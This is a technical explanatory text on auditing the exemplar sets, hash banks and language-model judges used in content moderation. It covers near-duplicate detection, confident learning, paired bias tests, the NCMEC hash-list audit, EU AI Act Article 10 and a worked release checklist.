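If an auditor finds a wrong entry in the exemplar set, its near-duplicates are probably wrong too. Near-duplicates of exemplars among the test items also make the checker look more accurate than it is. For example, if 350 of 1,000 test violations are near-duplicates of exemplars, and the checker catches all of those but only 80% of the rest, its measured catch rate is 87%, although its rate on new material is 80%.

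Larson and Leach found that 35.2% of documents in RVL-CDIP's test set had a duplicate or near-duplicate among the training documents. The share was 82% for specifications, which tend to follow templates, and 2% for file folders. Larson and Leach argue that perceptual hashes would have missed many of these pairs, because two scans of a page can differ too much and two copies of a form are filled in differently.

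They searched in two stages instead. An image model turned each page into a list of numbers, and a program used these to propose the ten most similar training pages for each test page. They then used a slower comparison of printed shapes and recognised text to identify the real matches. On 1,472 pairs they had judged by hand, this method made no false matches and found 83% of the true ones, so the 35.2% is a minimum.

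A search like this also turns up junk. RVL-CDIP contains 494 pages with the words "image not available", and 375 of them are labeled "advertisement". Larson and Leach trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and every one classified all 54 such pages in the test set as advertisements.

### Confident learning

Confident learning finds labels that are probably wrong by comparing them with a model's predictions. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes how the auditor first trains a classifier on part of the labelled data and uses it to predict labels for the rest. She repeats this with different parts until every item has a prediction from a model that was not trained on it.

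The method then sets a threshold for each label, equal to the average probability that the model gives that label on items that already carry it. Suppose the threshold for "allowed" is 0.9. If the model gives an image labelled "violation" a 0.93 probability of being allowed, the method counts the label as a probable error. At 0.85 it would not, even though the model still rates "allowed" as more likely. Separate thresholds prevent the method from flagging too many items when the model is overconfident about one label. If an item exceeds several thresholds, the method picks the label with the highest probability. The counts also give an estimate of how many labels are wrong in total.

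A bank of banned images has only one label, so the auditor would have to combine it with a bank of cleared images before training the classifier. She would also need the original images.

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) applied the method to ten well-known datasets. Five online workers reviewed each suspect item, and a label counted as wrong if fewer than three of them agreed with it. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the suspected errors, ranging from 15% for a set of handwritten digits to 90% for a set of sound clips. The confirmed errors made up at least 3.3% of the labels on average. Some false alarms were unusual pictures, such as an aeroplane seen from its own cockpit. The method can cut the number of items people have to check by as much as 90%, but people still have to check the items it flags,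 since about half of them had correct labels.

It also assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on an item's true label. This assumption fails when reviewers misread one dialect. If they label many harmless jokes in that dialect as harmful, the classifier learns to do the same, and its predictions match the wrong labels.

Larson and Leach reviewed the 40,000 test documents in RVL-CDIP and judged 11.8% of the labels wrong or doubtful. They compared this review with confident learning, which, depending on the classifier, estimated an error rate of 2% to 6% and found between 10.5% and 22.8% of the bad labels. Most of the errors followed a pattern, with memos labelled as letters and budgets as invoices. The method found the fewest errors with the most accurate classifier because that classifier had learned the pattern.

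Auditing is harder when the auditor has only a finished model trained on the suspect labels. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers until they reproduced at least 99% of the wrong labels in their data. On the noisiest human labels, checking where predictions and labels disagreed then found at most 1% of the errors. Their alternative examines which of the model's internal weights each item would change and tests whether that pattern fits another label better. It found 31% to 72% of the errors, and at least 94% of the labels it flagged were wrong. The results are preliminary, and the method needs a trained classifier, which a hash bank doesn't have.

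Labels from a language model may also be harder to audit. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) trained hate speech classifiers on labels from people or from language models. Classifiers trained on human labels had a confidence above 0.90 in 2% to 14% of their errors, compared with 11% to 39% for those trained on language model labels. An audit method that looks for uncertain predictions could therefore miss a larger share of the errors.

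An auditor can use confident learning to find extra errors but, because of these gaps, shouldn't treat a short list of flagged examples as evidence that the set is clean.

### Testing on harmless items

The auditor also has to run the checker on independent negatives, which are items she knows break no rule and which come from different sources than the exemplars. She needs many more independent negatives than relabelled entries. If the checker flags none of 300 harmless posts, its false positive rate is probably below 1%, but a 1% rate would still mean 9,990 wrong flags in the first section's example. If it flags none of 30,000, the rate is probably below one in 10,000. The 30,000 posts should come from many accounts. Each language or group needs its own set because false positive rates can differ between groups, as they did in the police face search.

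Negatives from the same source as the exemplars can hide a checker's reliance on irrelevant marks. About 92% of the pages in the RVL-CDIP dataset carry an identification code that lawyers stamped on them during the tobacco lawsuits the pages came from. Larson and Leach found that a classifier could identify the right category 69% of the time from the codes alone, and that a leading model lost 11 points of accuracy when they erased the codes. A moderation tool might similarly learn to recognize the logo of a channel that posts propaganda, and flag a news report that left the logo in the corner of the frame.

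### Changing one thing at a time

In a paired test, the auditor makes two versions of each item that differ only in a group marker, such as the name of a religion or a word from a dialect. A fair checker should usually treat both versions alike. Suppose that she tests a judge on 400 pairs of harmless comments about Christians and Muslims:

| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Flagged neither version | 340 |
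| Flagged both | 30 |
| Flagged only the version about Muslims | 24 |
| Flagged only the version about Christians | 6 |

The judge wrongly flags 13.5% of the comments about Muslims and 9% of those about Christians. Only the 30 pairs with different verdicts show whether the marker matters. If the marker made no difference, they would split about evenly, and a split as uneven as 24 to 6 would happen by chance about once in 700 tests.

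Swapping a marker can also change what a comment means. A word that insults a group may be friendly when its own members use it. People should therefore read the pairs before the judge evaluates them and discard those where the correct verdict changes. The test is less useful for a hash bank, because changing one word in a caption hardly alters the hash.

The auditor can test only the markers she thinks of. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to suggest other features that might sway a judge. The program rewrote the worse of two answers to include one of these features, such as unusual or novel information, and measured whether the judge chose it more often. It found between 14 and 48 such biases in each of seven judges. For Llama-3.1-8B, which Ahmad and colleagues used as a judge, the average error rate rose from 41.7% to 52.5%. Lai and colleagues counted any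 rise in the error rate as a bias, so some of the smaller biases may be due to chance. They didn't test group markers, but an auditor could use the same procedure to look for them.

### Removing exemplars to find the influential ones

A leave-one-out test measures how much each exemplar affects the results. For a judge, the auditor removes one worked example from the prompt, runs the test items again and compares the errors. Deleting an acceptance also changes the balance of labels, so it is better to replace it with another acceptance. Suppose a judge with six examples wrongly flags 40 of 500 items. Replacing any one of the first five examples gives between 36 and 43 wrong flags, but replacing the sixth gives 21. The sixth example deserves a closer look even if its label is correct.

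For a bank, nobody has to run anything again, because the log from the silent run records which entries each post matched. The auditor counts the flags that would disappear without the entry:

net benefit = correct flags that only this entry causes − wrong flags that only this entry causes.

An entry with 80 correct flags and 20 wrong ones scores 60, while the cartoon scores −2,000. If a wrong flag does more harm than a miss, the auditor can give wrong flags more weight. She should remove whole clusters of near-duplicates at once, because any remaining versions would match the same posts.

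### An audit of every entry

Checking a whole bank is possible when the stakes justify it. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US non-profit, keeps a list of hashes that technology companies use to find copies of child sexual abuse images and videos. In 2023 it hired Concentrix, which moderates content for large firms, to audit the list.

Concentrix (2024) reports that nine moderators reviewed all 538,922 images and videos between October and December 2023. Each item had two separate reviews against the definition of child pornography in US federal law. The moderators recorded 59 exceptions. Fifty items did not meet the definition, five were cartoons or anime, two showed people whose age the moderators could not determine, and two videos were damaged. NCMEC removed all 59 within five working days.

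The 59 exceptions amount to about one in 9,100 items, an excellent result and a far lower rate than a small sample could establish. A random sample of 300 items would have had only a 3% chance of including any of them.

However, the audit was less independent than a blind one. NCMEC trained the moderators on its technology and review systems and hosted the work at its own office, but gave no direction once the audit began. NCMEC's *Helping child survivors fight to remove sex abuse images* adds that the moderators used NCMEC's established protocols. They also knew NCMEC's verdict on every item, because their task was to agree or disagree with it. Concentrix does not report how many items its two reviewers disagreed on.

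Moderators also had little time for each item, roughly four to six seconds. They spent 40% to 65% of their working week reviewing. Assuming a 40-hour week, the nine of them had between 1,150 and 1,870 hours over the eight weeks for nearly 1.08 million reviews. They may have viewed many items at once, but 60% of the items were videos. A few seconds may be enough for most of this material, but not for judging whether someone is 17 or 19.

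Even a perfect audit of the list would not show how much abuse material the list lacks, or whether a platform's perceptual matching flags innocent photographs that resemble an entry. It would not cover hashes that NCMEC added later or the lists of other organisations, and another country's law may classify some of the images differently.

### Datasheets and Article 10

A datasheet describes how a dataset was made and what it is for. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2021) proposed the format, with questions about the dataset's purpose, contents, collection, labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance. Some questions cover known errors, which groups of people the data identifies, and who will correct mistakes later. A datasheet would have exposed a gap like RVL-CDIP's missing category definitions. But datasheets are voluntary, and an author can answer "unknown"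 or describe a biased dataset accurately without fixing it.

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act goes further for high-risk systems. Providers must examine their training, validation and testing data for biases likely to harm people's safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and must take measures against any they find. The data must also be sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Article 10 sets no maximum error rate and no sample size. Like the duty of human oversight, it will not apply to biometric and law enforcement systems until December 2027.

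It is doubtful whether Article 10 covers exemplars. The Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters, and neither a face database nor the examples in a prompt are used that way. The Act's term for the database used in face searches is "reference database", which does not appear in Article 10. The items an auditor uses to test a high-risk system are more clearly testing data. An operator who audits only what the article plainly covers could test the software carefully and never check the photographs it searches.

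Testing for bias often requires sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity or religion. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 added Article 4a, which covers the use of such data. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that providers of high-risk systems may exceptionally process it when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that synthetic or anonymised data would not do, and must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. DLA Piper points out that a provider has to meet all of the safeguards. The permission also extends to other AI systems, which could help a platform that uses a language-model judge for moderation.

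### When annotators share a bias or the rule is disputed

Annotators who share a misunderstanding with the people who built the bank will approve the same wrong entries. To check for this, the auditor can give the same 300 entries to a second panel that knows the language or the movement better. If the first panel finds no errors and the second finds six, the 1% limit can't be relied on, and the auditor should use the second panel's labels for that group.

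Many platforms don't know the ethnicity, religion or first language of the people whose posts they check. An auditor can use the caption's language or the account's country as a substitute, but this hides differences within a language. If 10% of English posts are in a dialect with a 5% false positive rate and the rest have a rate of 0.1%, the average for English is about 0.6%. Paired tests help because the auditor inserts the marker herself and doesn't need to know who wrote the original.

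Careful people sometimes disagree because the rule doesn't settle the case. Forcing a majority verdict would hide this, so annotators should have a third option, "disputed". Larson and Leach kept such a category, and their error rate rises from 10.5% to 11.5% if disputed entries count as errors. If a bank is used to remove posts automatically, it seems safest to count a disputed entry as a failure. The operator could still keep the entry and send its matches to a reviewer.

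Finally, the audit covers only the entries and posts of one period. A silent run during a fortnight without attacks can't show how a photograph of an attacker will perform after the next attack, when newspapers start to publish it.

### A worked pass-or-fail sheet

The operator should set the release conditions before the audit, while nobody knows which ones the exemplar set will fail. In a fictional example, a platform wants to use a bank of 100,000 extremist images to remove posts automatically. About 70,000 of the images have captions in English, 20,000 in Arabic and 10,000 in Spanish.

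| Check | Condition for release | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries with a labeller and rule version on record | All 100,000 | 97,800 | Fail |
| Wrong entries in a random 300, English | 0 | 0 | Pass |
| Wrong entries in a random 300, Arabic | 0 | 4 | Fail |
| Wrong entries in a random 300, Spanish | 0 | 0 | Pass |
| The 500 entries with the most matches in a silent run | Annotators check all and no wrong ones remain | 3 wrong, deleted with 11 near-copies | Pass |
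| Flags on 30,000 harmless posts, English | At most 1 | 0 | Pass |
| Flags on 30,000 harmless posts, Arabic | At most 1 | 7 | Fail |
| Flags on 30,000 harmless posts, Spanish | At most 1 | 1 | Pass |
| Matches among 200 violations that users reported, each language | At least 120 | English 164, Arabic 150, Spanish 82 | Fail for Spanish |
| Time to remove a planted wrong entry after successful appeals | 24 hours | 9 hours | Pass |

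The platform can switch on automatic removal for English, except for any of the 2,200 entries without full records, whose matches go to reviewers. Spanish fails only on coverage, which causes misses rather than wrong removals, so the platform can release the Spanish entries too while its staff look for what the bank lacks. One flag in 30,000 harmless posts is still consistent with a true rate as high as about one in 6,300. If people post a million harmless Spanish images a day, up to about 160 of those could be wrongly removed, and the platform has to decide whether it accepts that.

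Arabic matches should go to reviewers who read Arabic. Four errors in a sample of 300 suggest about 270 wrong entries among the 20,000, and there could be as many as 600. Relabelling all 20,000 with three annotators would take 2,000 hours. But suppose the records show that three of the four errors came from one labeller, who judged 1,500 entries. Rechecking those entries would take 150 hours and may remove most of the errors. The auditor then has to draw a fresh sample of 300, because the platform has already corrected the errors in the old one.

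If the audit allows no errors in 300 entries, a bank with only 0.1% of its entries wrong will fail about a quarter of the time. An operator who finds that too strict can draw about 630 entries and allow up to two errors, which gives the same 1% limit and passes such a bank about 97% of the time.

### When to reopen the audit

The sheet should also list the events that reopen the audit and what each one requires.

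| Event | What to recheck |
|---|---|
| A run of successful appeals against one entry | The entry, its near-duplicates and other entries from the same labeller |
| A change in the rule | Every entry judged under the old wording |
| A bulk import from another company, or a new language | A random 300 of the new entries, and harmless posts in that language |
| A new threshold or new matching software | The tests on harmless posts and on reported violations |
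| A sudden rise in an entry's matches | The entry, and a sample of the new posts |
| Reviewers uphold more of the planted false positives | The review, and the threshold that relied on it |

A "run" of successful appeals should be defined numerically. If 10% of appeals normally succeed, five or more successes in six appeals would occur by chance for about one in every 18,000 entries that receive six appeals. That is enough evidence to pause the entry automatically, as Meta's circuit breaker does.

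Slow growth is easier to overlook because no single day looks unusual. If the platform adds 1,000 entries a week, about a third of its bank will be new a year after the audit. Relabelling a random 300 of the new entries every three months would take about 30 hours each time.
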